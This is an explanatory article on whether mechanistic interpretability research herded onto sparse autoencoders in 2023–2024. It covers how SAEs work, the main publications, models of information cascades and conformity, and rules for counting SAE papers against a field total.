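# Measuring herding on sparse autoencoders in interpretability research, from papers, forum posts and workshop submissions

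## Sparse autoencoders, the wave of 2023 and 2024, and the question of herding

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers of arithmetic. These numbers are the network's activations, and each position in a list is a neuron. Anyone with a copy of the model can read the activations, but working out what they mean is harder. In 2023 and 2024, a good part of the field concentrated on one tool for doing this, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

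Many researchers may have taken up sparse autoencoders because the method was good and they saw that for themselves, or because everyone else had taken it up, which is herding. The field's papers and posts are public, so anyone can count them, but a sensible count requires some knowledge of the method, the publications that spread it, and the places where researchers post their work.

### The trouble with neurons

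The single neuron is the natural unit to study, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and seeing one active tells you very little.

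The favoured explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts, or "features", than it has neurons by giving each feature its own mixture of neurons. The mixtures have to overlap, because a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, the meaningful units are directions (particular mixtures of neurons), and the researcher's job is to recover them from activations that mix them together. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models really consist of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

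### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes a list of activations, x, and produces a code, c, which holds one strength for every direction in the dictionary. The decoder adds up the dictionary directions in those strengths and so arrives at x̂, an attempt to rebuild x:

c = ReLU(E x + a)

x̂ = D c + b

E and D are tables of learned weights, a and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The columns of D are the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

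L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The right term is the sparsity penalty, which is a constant α, picked by the researcher, times the sum of all the strengths in the code. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained with this loss in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, but they used one weight matrix for both the encoder and the decoder and left out the decoder's offset.

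An example with invented numbers shows what the penalty does. Suppose a model has two neurons and three features. Korean text activates only neuron 1, with direction (1, 0), citations activate only neuron 2, with direction (0, 1), and HTTP requests activate both, with direction (0.6, 0.8). This is a small case of superposition, with three features sharing two neurons, and both neurons are polysemantic. The activations (3, 4) could be 3 units of Korean text plus 4 units of citations, or 5 units of HTTP request, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both codes rebuild the activations perfectly, so their reconstruction error is the same. With α at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for the Korean-plus-citations code and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the HTTP code, so training favours the HTTP code, which has a single active feature.

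The encoder can compute each slot's value with simple arithmetic. For the HTTP slot, it adds the two neurons, multiplies the sum by 2.5 and subtracts 12.5, which gives 5. For the Korean slot, it subtracts three quarters of neuron 2 from neuron 1, which gives 0. For the citation slot, it subtracts four thirds of neuron 1 from neuron 2, which also gives 0.

The penalty also makes the trained network underestimate how strongly a feature is present. In the same illustration, lowering the HTTP strength from 5 to 4.95 reduces the total loss from 0.5 to 0.4975. Researchers treat this shrinkage as a defect, and many papers propose repairs. One popular repair, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths in the code. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen variants of the basic design, some that change the architecture and some that change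 the training.

Real dictionaries have far more than three entries. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, trained on 8 billion samples of activations.

### The wave, by its main publications

Cunningham and colleagues trace sparse dictionary learning, the mathematical problem underlying sparse autoencoders, to work from 1997. A 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic on toy models of superposition started the recent wave. It named dictionary learning as one of three ways to recover the hidden features, and more than one group took up the suggestion.

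Cunningham and colleagues published their SAE work in September 2023. They were based at small organisations (EleutherAI, the MATS training programme, Apollo Research and the Bristol AI Safety Centre) and studied small open models. To score a feature, they had a language model write a description of it and then predict from that description where else the feature would be active. SAE features beat single neurons and several older decompositions on this test, although the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared by the last one. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed on 4 October 2023 with a far more detailed study of a one-layer model. *Towards Monosemanticity* acknowledged that others had investigated SAEs independently, in response to the same 2022 paper.

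It was unclear whether the method would scale from a one-layer model to a commercial one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), published on 21 May 2024, showed that it could. The team trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any given token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. As a limitation, the team reported that about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

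In June 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al.) reported a 16-million-feature SAE trained at OpenAI on GPT-4, with only 7% of its features dead. The paper compares its results with Anthropic's, but a project of that size was very likely under way before Anthropic published on 21 May, so the gap of a few weeks is weak evidence that OpenAI was responding. Publication dates lag behind the decisions that matter for measuring herding, by an amount nobody outside the laboratory knows.

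In August 2024, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 ready-made SAEs for the company's open Gemma 2 models. Training them took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The researchers said they released the SAEs because the cost of training a full set had kept research outside industry small, despite "recent excitement". Outside researchers could now download SAEs that had previously required a laboratory's budget to train.

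They also noted that there was still no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE. Bricken and colleagues had searched for a single satisfactory number ten months earlier without finding one. A low loss shows that the code is sparse and rebuilds the activations, but it is only weak evidence that the features mean anything. This matters for herding because a researcher who cannot easily check whether a method works has more reason to rely on others' opinions.

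By the end of 2024, the turn to SAEs was clear to researchers in the field. *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), the abstract of an invited talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, called them "a big focus of recent mechanistic interpretability work". Neel Nanda was well placed to know, as a co-author of *Gemma Scope* and an organiser of the field's workshop that summer, but he gave no count to support this impression. His talk was about how well the method had held up, which on some later tests was less well than many had hoped. Work on SAEs continued nonetheless, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies in language processing alone.

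### Where the field posts its work

Turning a count like 138 into SAEs' share of the field's work requires a list that also includes work on other topics. Three public records come close to providing one.

arXiv is an open online repository where scientists post papers, usually before or instead of journal publication. Moderators check that a submission is on topic and of scholarly value, and an endorsement system checks that authors belong to the scientific community, but nobody peer-reviews the papers. University groups and company laboratories both post there. Not everything important arrives on time, however. Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on its own website, and Templeton and colleagues put it on arXiv only in May 2026, so a count of arXiv papers from 2024 misses one of the most prominent SAE papers of that year.

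The Alignment Forum is a discussion site, launched in 2018, for research on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human values. According to AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a question-and-answer page with text from 2021, some 50 to 100 members can post without review. Everyone else submits a piece for approval, or posts it on the sister site LessWrong and hopes that a member or administrator promotes it. The record therefore reflects what a small group finds interesting as well as what people write. It also mixes research reports with notices such as *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024), in which an organiser announced the field's first academic workshop and asked for papers.

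That workshop, a one-day event at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna on 27 July 2024, is the remaining record. It accepted 93 papers, according to its site (ICML, 2024), and reviewing was double-blind. The workshop was non-archival, so acceptance did not count as formal publication and authors could submit the same work elsewhere. In a newsletter about a later edition, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), the organisers said they welcomed work at any stage because the workshop was non-archival. A count of workshop papers will therefore include early work, including student projects, and there is a fair chance that the same paper also appears on arXiv.

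Submissions for the 2024 workshop closed on 29 May, eight days after *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared and before the OpenAI and Google DeepMind papers did. The 93 papers therefore mostly show how researchers responded to the work of autumn 2023.

### Growth, concentration and herding

More SAE papers appeared in 2024 than in 2022, but that increase alone is little evidence of herding because the whole field was growing. In April 2024, members of Anthropic's interpretability team estimated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, and called the field small but "growing quite quickly". By late 2025, the field's workshop at NeurIPS drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. We can't calculate a growth rate from these figures because one counts jobs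 and the other counts attendees, but together they suggest that the field grew.

In a growing field the number of papers on any topic tends to rise. Take two years with invented totals:

- Year one: 50 mechanistic interpretability papers, 10 of them on SAEs. SAE share: 20%.
- Year two: 200 mechanistic interpretability papers, 40 of them on SAEs. SAE share: 20%.

The number of SAE papers has quadrupled, but the SAE share, meaning SAE papers divided by all mechanistic interpretability papers in the same record and period, has not changed. Someone who counted only SAE papers would conclude that researchers were rushing into the topic.

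Suppose instead that year two had brought 100 SAE papers out of 200. The field's output would then have become more concentrated, meaning less evenly spread over its topics. Concentration can rise without any researcher copying another. Anthropic's team had 17 people in April 2024, about a third of the estimated positions in the world, and Templeton and colleagues write that scaling SAEs had been a major priority for that team since the previous autumn. One employer's plan could shift a field of that size. So could a common cause, an outside event that influences many people at once. For example, *Gemma Scope* made SAE research less resource-intensive for everyone on the same day. The ICML workshop's call for papers listed SAEs among its topics, and the organisers wrote that they were "particularly excited to see work building on recent successes using dictionary learning".

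A researcher herds when she chooses a topic because others chose it, beyond what her own evidence about its value supports. In rational convergence, by contrast, many researchers settle on one method because the evidence available to each supports it and one more researcher on it still adds something. Acting on a persuasive paper is not herding, since the paper is evidence. The problem starts when a researcher bases her choice on how many people have already made it, or on who they are, and it gets worse if those people were themselves copying others (economists call this an information cascade).

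Some evidence about why the earliest adopters chose SAEs points away from herding. Bricken and colleagues write that after 2022 they explored all three routes in the toy-models paper. They tried to build models without superposition, but found that neurons could still be polysemantic. They tried standard dictionary learning and ran into overfitting. They settled on the SAE partly because it could handle very large datasets. This is their own account, written after the SAE had produced results, but it suggests that they tested the alternatives before choosing it.

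Researchers who took up SAEs later left much less evidence of their reasons. Shu and colleagues, in their account of the field up to 2025, write that after the big laboratories' results more researchers had "begun to follow this approach", a phrase that fits every explanation equally well. A doctoral student's arXiv paper would look the same whether she started on SAEs in the autumn of 2024 because Google DeepMind had just made the weights freely available, because the published features convinced her, or because everyone she met at the Vienna workshop was training one.

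## Why researchers crowd onto one method

Each possible reason for joining a wave of research has different implications for how the field should behave. If people were copying one another, a little bad news might make many of them leave at once, whereas people who came for the free software would have little reason to leave. Anyone measuring herding needs to know these differences first, because they determine what to record besides the SAE share.

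### Copying people who may know something

Suppose a newcomer has to choose between two methods, one of which is better. She has read a few papers and run a small experiment, but her evidence is far from decisive. She can also see what the people before her chose, and it would be foolish to ignore their choices, because they had evidence too. In 1992 two papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and one by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how learning from other people's choices, though sensible, can lead a whole group to pick the worse option. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) lays out the simplest version of the argument.

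Suppose researchers choose between two methods one after another, and each method is equally likely at the start to be the better one. Each researcher has her own evidence, called a private signal, and sees every earlier choice but not the evidence behind it. For illustration, assume that each signal is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that a researcher follows her own signal when the evidence available to her is exactly balanced.

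The first researcher has only his own signal about which of two methods is better, so he follows it. The second can work out his signal from his choice. If her own signal agrees, she makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and she follows her own, so her choice reveals her signal either way.

If the first two people both chose A, the third person knows of two signals for A. Even if her own signal favours B, A is ahead two to one, so she chooses A whatever her signal. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. Everyone after her also chooses A, which is the information cascade. If the first two people chose differently, their signals cancel and the third person decides as if she were the first.

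The first two signals are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, and the next pair has the same odds. The group therefore settles on the worse method with probability 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%.

Copying benefits each person who does it, since she would be wrong 30% of the time on her own, but the group does worse than it could. If 21 people pooled their signals and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 2.6% of the time. In the cascade, between three and four people on average decide on their own evidence before the copying starts, and the other signals go unused. Copying can be rational for every person and still bad for the field, because a person who copies keeps her evidence from the people after her and isn't harmed by doing so.

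The result depends on what undecided people do. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume they toss a coin, and if each signal is right 70% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade under their formula is about 25%. The coin toss raises this chance because the second person sometimes copies the first on a toss, so two matching choices may reflect only one signal. A related result in the survey is that overconfident people can help, because someone who overrates her own evidence follows it when she ought to be undecided, which leaves better information for everyone after her.

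A leader who is only slightly better informed can cause everyone else to ignore their own evidence. Suppose the first person's signal is right 71% of the time and everybody else's 70%. The second person then defers to him even when her own signal disagrees, and so does everyone after her. The group is wrong 29% of the time, however large it is. In this model, if outside researchers saw only that Anthropic had chosen SAEs, and thought its judgement a little better than their own, they would all follow immediately.

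Cascades are also fragile. Once A leads by two, a person who looks only at the earlier choices should be about 84% confident that A is better, or 70% if her own signal disagrees. These figures are the same after 5 copiers as after 500, since the copiers add no evidence. If someone then publishes one result against A, no more reliable than a single private signal, the lead drops from two to one. The next person whose own signal favours B now has evenly balanced evidence and chooses B. Even the possibility that the better option has changed can break a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case in which, after 100 people have chosen, there is a 5% chance that the better option has become the worse one. The next person goes back to her own signal, and the group ends up switching a little over 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as it should.

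The cascade model fits a research field imperfectly. Researchers publish results as well as choices, and a group that can see all of its members' evidence eventually finds the right answer. But researchers often leave out what they tried and dropped, which newcomers would want to know. Cascades also need choices that are nearly all-or-nothing. A researcher who can move a fifth of her time to SAEs reveals something about how strong her evidence is, while a student who picks a thesis topic reveals much less.

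### Wanting company, and settling by luck

Unlike people in a cascade, people who conform may not believe they are making the better choice. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, the philosophers Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) cite a classic experiment in which people had to either agree with their peers' obviously wrong judgement or contradict it in public. People agreed about 30% of the time. Weatherall and O'Connor built a simulation to study how this tendency affects science.

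Their scientists repeatedly choose between two methods with unknown success rates, try the one they prefer, and share the results with their neighbours in a network. Each scientist values a method at

estimated success rate + w × (neighbours who use it − neighbours who use the other one)

where w is the weight she gives to fitting in. Take someone with nine neighbours, all on the same method. If she joins them she gains 9w, and if she leaves she loses 9w, a gap of 18w. With w at 0.1 that gap is 1.8, and two success rates can never differ by more than 1, so no evidence could move her. With w at 0.0005 the gap is 0.009, and a real difference of five percentage points would win.

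Weatherall and O'Connor ran this model with ten scientists on random networks, choosing between methods that succeeded 50% and 55% of the time. With w at 0.0005, everyone settled on the better method in 96% of runs. With w at 0.1, that fell to 55%, little better than chance, and in another 44% everyone settled on the worse one. With strong conformity (w at 0.5), communities found the best of three methods 34% of the time, the best of four 25% and the best of five 19%, about the same as guessing at random. Without conformity, they found the best of five more than 88% of the time. Conformity did less harm when the better method was much better.

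With w at 1, all ten scientists used the same method in 99% of runs, but all ten believed in it in only about 16%. Counting papers shows what researchers worked on but may miss their doubts, so an anonymous survey would be a better way to check for conformity. In networks made of two tight cliques with a single link between them, strong conformity left the cliques using different methods in 25% to 50% of runs. A gap in SAE share between, say, the Alignment Forum and university papers could therefore arise even if neither group had better evidence.

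Social influence can also make a method's share settle at a level reached more or less by luck. *Management Fads, Pedagogies, and other Soft Technologies* (Bendor, Huberman and Wu, 2018) models people who choose partly on their own judgement and partly in proportion to how many others have already chosen each option. If people only imitate, and each option starts with one supporter, every final split is equally likely. The share still settles after a few hundred choices, because by then one more person hardly changes it.

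If judgement has any weight, the share drifts towards the level that independent judgement would produce, but this can take a very long time. With a 10% weight on judgement, Bendor and colleagues' equation implies that, on average, more than half of the starting gap remains after 1,000 people have chosen. A flat SAE share would therefore be weak evidence that the field had found the right level. Bendor and colleagues also suspect that people rely more on their peers when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for SAEs.

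### Careers

A researcher may join a popular topic because it is safer for her reputation. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, distinguish reputation from learning as explanations of why investors and analysts move together, and the same distinction makes sense for scientists. If a student spends a year on an obscure method and it fails, future employers may doubt her judgement. They are less likely to doubt it if she spends the year on SAEs and they fail, because many others made the same choice. She could therefore choose SAEs even if her own evidence favoured the obscure method and she thought that nobody else had better information.

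Careers should also affect the kind of work people do. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, model scientists who compete to publish first. The model predicts that the most promising projects attract the most entrants, who then rush and produce the lowest-quality work. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that rewarding whoever is first discourages people from repeating earlier studies. If careers drove the SAE wave, we'd expect many quick papers that each introduce a new variant, and few that check somebody else's result. The thirteen SAE variants that Shu and colleagues list are consistent with this, but equally consistent with people repairing known defects.

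### Cheaper tools, and events that reach everyone

By late 2024, starting an SAE project had become much easier. SAELens, an open-source library, handled the training and analysis. Neuronpedia, a website, let anyone browse the features of published SAEs. The *Gemma Scope* release removed most of the need to train an SAE.

Suppose a newcomer has six months, and existing tools would give her first results on SAEs after one month, whereas a less popular method would need three months of programming first (both numbers are invented). She could reasonably choose SAEs even if she thought the other method somewhat more promising. Other people's choices matter to her because those people built the tools, which save her time but aren't evidence that SAEs work. This isn't herding, since the time saved is real and she can check it herself. It can still keep a field on one method, because users improve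 the tools, the better tools attract more users, and nobody writes software for the rival method.

A common cause such as *Gemma Scope* should lead researchers who have never met to adopt the method at about the same time, and the rise in adoption should fade once those with a reason to adopt have done so. If researchers copy each other, each adopter gives the next person a reason to adopt, so the method should spread from early adopters to people who follow their work. One event can cause both patterns. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a public announcement only slightly more reliable than each person's own signal starts a cascade with the first person, while a slightly better-informed leader starts one with the second.

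### When most of the field should be on one method

If one method really is better, most researchers should probably be using it, so crowding isn't necessarily a sign of a problem or just a matter of convenience. How many should use it depends on the marginal return, meaning what one more researcher adds.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, worked this out for a community of N researchers and two methods. If n people work on a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance it would have with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Early recruits add a lot and later ones add less and less. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed, so their chances simply add up. The best number of people to put on the leading method is then

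n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

In an invented example, 50 researchers choose between a leading method with p₁ = 0.6 and a rival with p₂ = 0.2, and k = 0.05. The formula gives (2.5 + 1.1) / 0.1 = 36, so the best split puts 36 people on the leading method and 14 on the rival. The community then has a 60.2% chance of success, compared with 55.1% if all 50 work on the leading method.

At that split, one more person adds about half a percentage point to the chance of success on either method, so moving anyone would not help. The average is about 1.4 points per researcher on the leading method and 0.7 on the rival, so someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the 14 researchers on the rival were wasting their time. If all 50 worked on the leading method, the last to join would add a quarter of a point, while moving one person to the rival would add almost a full point there.

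In this example, the ideal share is 72% and 100% is too much. The community could still reach 100% without any copying, because if all 50 researchers read the same evidence and each picks the method with the better prospects, they all pick the same one. Kitcher argued that people who each reason well about which method is best can still divide their work badly. So a high SAE share doesn't show that a field is overcrowded, and even an overcrowded field may have become so without herding.

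Kitcher also asked whether less noble motives might help. Suppose researchers care only about a prize, and everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With all 50 on the leader, each has a 1.10% chance of the prize. The first person to switch to the rival would have a 0.98% chance, so nobody switches. If both methods respond four times as fast to extra people (k = 0.2), the first person to switch would have a 3.6% chance, against 1.2% for those who stay, and people switch until 11 are on the rival.

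| 50 researchers, invented prospects | Methods respond slowly (k = 0.05) | Methods respond fast (k = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the leading method | 55.1% chance of success | 60.0% |
| Best split | 36 and 14: 60.2% | 28 and 22: 79.5% |
| Prize-seekers | 50 and 0: 55.1% | 39 and 11: 77.8% |

Ambition therefore spreads researchers across methods only when a small team can make progress on a neglected one. Michael Strevens took a similar idea further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that giving credit to whoever is first steers scientists towards a division of labour that is good for society. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), he looked at how this can go wrong. His definition of "herding" differs from the one in the cascade literature, because he uses the word for an outcome, where a research programme has far more people than the optimum, whatever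 their reasons for joining.

Kitcher found that a community can also get stuck on one method when the alternatives achieve little until enough people work on them. One researcher who switches accomplishes almost nothing, so a large community can stay with the same method even though everyone would gain from a split. It helps if several people switch together, for instance when the head of a laboratory moves the whole group. In a count of papers, the resulting cluster looks like imitation but may come from one person's decision.

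These models can't tell us what the correct SAE share was for 2024. Weisberg (2010) points out in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* that they assume everyone knows how the others are divided among methods and how much each method gains from added effort. In interpretability, nobody knew even roughly how much each method would gain. The models still support having most people on the leading method and some elsewhere, as long as the rival has a reasonable chance of success and each extra person on the leading method adds less than the one before.

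The formula also treats the prospects as known, whereas researchers in a real field have to discover them. Early agreement is risky because a method that nobody uses produces no new evidence, so a mistake about it can last. Zollman (2009) illustrates this with stomach ulcers. Doctors gave up the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers in the mid-twentieth century, but in 2005 Robin Warren and Barry Marshall received a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria are the main cause.

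In Zollman's simulations, communities in which everyone sees everyone's results are more likely to get stuck in this way, because one run of misleading results can turn the whole group against the better option. Communities in which each scientist hears from only two neighbours find the truth more often but take longer. Weisberg reports that fully connected groups of ten, when they did find the truth, got there about five times faster. Zollman concludes that diversity is valuable only for a while, and that a field that never converges has also failed. This supports delaying agreement, for a length of time that depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

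SAE researchers may have converged because they were following results, as scientists should, but this justifies convergence only if the results are a good guide. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who build theories from limited data and borrow parts of one another's theories. The simulated scientists judged a theory by how well it fitted the data they had, while Louis and Dubova could also measure how well it fitted the simulated world.

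The simulated scientists overestimated their theories however they chose whom to learn from, but they did so more when they favoured the theories that looked most successful. They eliminated bad theories efficiently but explored less and missed better ones. Their overestimation was also greater on harder problems. Each simulated theory happened to be a small autoencoder, though not a sparse one. A simulation can't show that the same thing happened in interpretability, but the SAE loss was a similarly imperfect guide.

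### Telling the causes apart

Differences in timing and in the reaction to bad news mostly follow from the models. The difference in the variety of work needs a little more support, and some comes from an experiment. *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) describes a study by Boudreau and Lakhani in which 733 programmers worked on the same task, some under rules that kept them from communicating. Those who couldn't communicate tried a much wider range of approaches. A narrowing range of work is therefore a sign that people are influencing each other, though people who all download the same software would also produce similar papers.

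The comparison of newcomers with veterans is the most speculative. Most of these models assume that everyone has evidence of about the same quality, but real researchers differ a great deal. Newcomers should copy more than veterans because they have few results of their own to weigh against other people's choices. They also need jobs more urgently and gain more from ready-made tools, so a rush of newcomers fits several causes equally well. If veterans who had tried the alternatives adopted the method first, that would suggest convergence. Several causes can operate at once, and separating them in real data takes statistical tests as well as dates.

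| Cause | Timing | Reaction to bad news | Variety of work | Newcomers against veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | A few early choices, then nearly everyone | One credible failure can send people back to their own judgement | Low, because people drop alternatives that their own evidence favoured | Newcomers copy most; veterans with strong evidence hold out |
| Conformity | Spreads between people who know one another | Little until colleagues leave, despite private doubts | Low within a clique, but cliques may differ | Depends on social ties more than on experience |
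| Career incentives | Follows jobs, funding and accepted papers | People stay until the rewards move | Many quick variants, few replications | Newcomers join most, because they need jobs |
| Cheaper shared tools | Rises after each release | Slow exit, because the tools stay cheap | Many studies of the same few models and released SAEs | Newcomers gain most; veterans often have their own software |
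| Common cause | A jump after a dated event, even among strangers | Little, unless the news undoes the reason for joining | Clusters around the theme of the event | Both groups move together |
| Rational convergence | Follows published results and levels off as the marginal return falls | People leave in proportion to how far the news lowers the method's prospects | Wide, with a minority still on rival methods | Veterans move first or at the same time, because they can judge the evidence |

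## Choosing labels, totals and a concentration index

Separating these causes requires the SAE share, but two people can get very different shares from the same papers. One might count only papers about SAEs, while the other counts every paper that uses one. They might also divide by different totals. Either choice can change the share severalfold, so it's best to write the rules down before counting. Someone who has already seen the results can easily find rules to support either conclusion about herding.

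### A coding rule with three levels

A coding rule is the written rule that decides whether a paper or post counts as SAE work. A useful one has three levels:

- Subject: the main contribution is about SAEs, for example a new design, a set of trained SAEs, a test of their quality or a criticism of them.
- Tool: the authors use an SAE to learn about something else, such as how a model refuses a request.
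- Mention: the authors discuss SAEs or compare their own method with one, but their main result doesn't depend on an SAE.

Titles are a poor guide to the level. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, which Lamsiyah and colleagues review, belongs at the tool level despite its title, because its finding is about how language models learn from rewards.

Suppose a record holds 200 mechanistic interpretability papers, and SAEs are the subject of 40, a tool in 30 and only mentioned in 60 (all invented numbers). The SAE share is 20% if only the subject level counts, 35% if the tool level counts too, and 65% if mentions are also included. The 65% figure is not very informative, because authors routinely cite popular methods they have no plans to use.

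*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) similarly sorts papers by the role of chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Among 276 arXiv papers with interpretability as a central goal, 20 (7.2%) treated chain of thought as the explanation itself, and 81 (29.3%) used it as one component of a larger method. Chain of thought's share of these papers is therefore 7% or 37%, depending on whether the second group is counted.

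A study of herding should report the subject and tool shares separately, because a researcher who writes a paper about SAEs has committed a project to them, while one who downloads a dictionary for a single experiment may have spent only a week. If tools that were easier to use drove the rise in SAE work, the tool share should have grown most after the *Gemma Scope* release.

Separating researchers who built an SAE from those who used an existing one gives a different split. Lamsiyah and colleagues code a study as "adopted" if it uses or compares an existing dictionary and building one isn't its main contribution. At least 64 of their 138 studies have this code. The definition would also cover a study of the flaws in someone else's SAE, even though SAEs are the subject of that study.

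### Borderline cases

A transcoder is a sparse network like an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Lamsiyah and colleagues include transcoders in their survey and label them a "functional alternative". A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers or several models at once. Someone who moves from SAEs to either method has hardly changed topic. Nanda, for example, worked on both *Gemma Scope* and the 2024 transcoder paper. It makes sense to count both methods but tag them so that a sceptical reader can exclude them.

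The count also needs a rule for older work on sparse coding. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, call sparse coding a longstanding interest of language researchers and cite seven papers from 2018 to 2023. The older papers fit better in the total than in the SAE count, because most researchers who started working on SAEs in 2024 were probably responding to the newer work.

Papers that criticise SAEs should count as SAE work. In early 2024, for instance, a forum post reported that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 board features in a model trained on the game Othello, but its author had still chosen to spend his time on SAEs. Papers that propose a rival method and run an SAE only for comparison should not count, because their authors chose to work on something else.

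| Case | Suggested ruling | Effect of the opposite ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders and crosscoders | Count, with a tag | Lowers the share from mid-2024 onwards and can turn a rise into a plateau |
| Older sparse coding | Total only | Raises the share in the early years, so the later rise looks smaller |
| Criticism of SAEs | Subject, with a tag for the verdict | Lowers the share as doubts spread, as if researchers had left |
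| Rival method with an SAE as comparison | Mention | Raises the share while researchers move to rivals |
| Theory of superposition without an SAE | Mention | Raises the share most in 2022 and early 2023 |

### Choosing the total

The SAE share of all machine learning papers is easy to misread, because it also rises when interpretability grows faster than the rest of machine learning. Suppose mechanistic interpretability grows from 1% to 2% of machine learning papers while SAEs remain at 20% of mechanistic interpretability papers (invented figures). The SAE share of machine learning papers then doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, even though interpretability researchers are no more likely to work on SAEs than before.

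Using all interpretability papers as the total has the same problem in a milder form, but it includes researchers who came to SAEs from older interpretability methods. The choice that matters here is what someone already in the field decides to work on. A total limited to mechanistic interpretability papers matches that choice best, but those papers are hard to find.

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" returned 23 publications for 2024, while searching for "interpretable machine learning" returned 960. A hypothetical ten SAE papers would be 43% of the first total and 1% of the second.

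The figure of 23 is far too low as a count of the field's work. A database of formal publications would miss most of the 93 papers at the non-archival ICML workshop, for example. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe two problems with such searches, "exclusion" (missing relevant papers that don't use the search phrase) and "broadness" (including papers that have nothing to do with neural networks). Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" alone returned too many irrelevant papers, since biologists, physicists and engineers also look for mechanisms. Adding "neural networks" excluded too many relevant ones.

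A search that is too broad lowers the SAE share, because the extra papers are almost never about SAEs. Missing relevant papers probably raises it, because those papers are often by people who study a network's internals under an older name, few of whom use SAEs. The two errors would cancel out only by luck.

Taking the SAE count from one source and the total from another can also produce a misleading share. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports 100 mechanistic interpretability papers in 2025, and Lamsiyah and colleagues' collection contains 53 SAE studies for the same year. A share of 53% would be meaningless because the 100 papers come from three venues, whereas the 53 studies come from at least five conferences and from preprints, and some of them are about transcoders or other alternatives.

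### The moving meaning of "mechanistic"

Even with a perfect search, people would disagree about what belongs in the total. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic" in interpretability research. The effects on the SAE share in this table are inferred from their definitions, and nobody has measured them.

| Meaning | What goes into the total | Likely effect on the SAE share |
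|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Unclear, because SAE papers that only describe features drop out too |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a network's internals | Lower, because many older kinds of study come in |
| Narrow cultural | Anything from the mechanistic interpretability community | Highest, because SAEs were most popular there |
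| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Lowest |

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits, the connected parts of a network that carry out a computation, from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. The term spread after he and his colleagues moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Language researchers had by then been studying the insides of such models for years, often with similar methods. Shu and colleagues also note that people were labelling individual neurons well before anyone called this work mechanistic.

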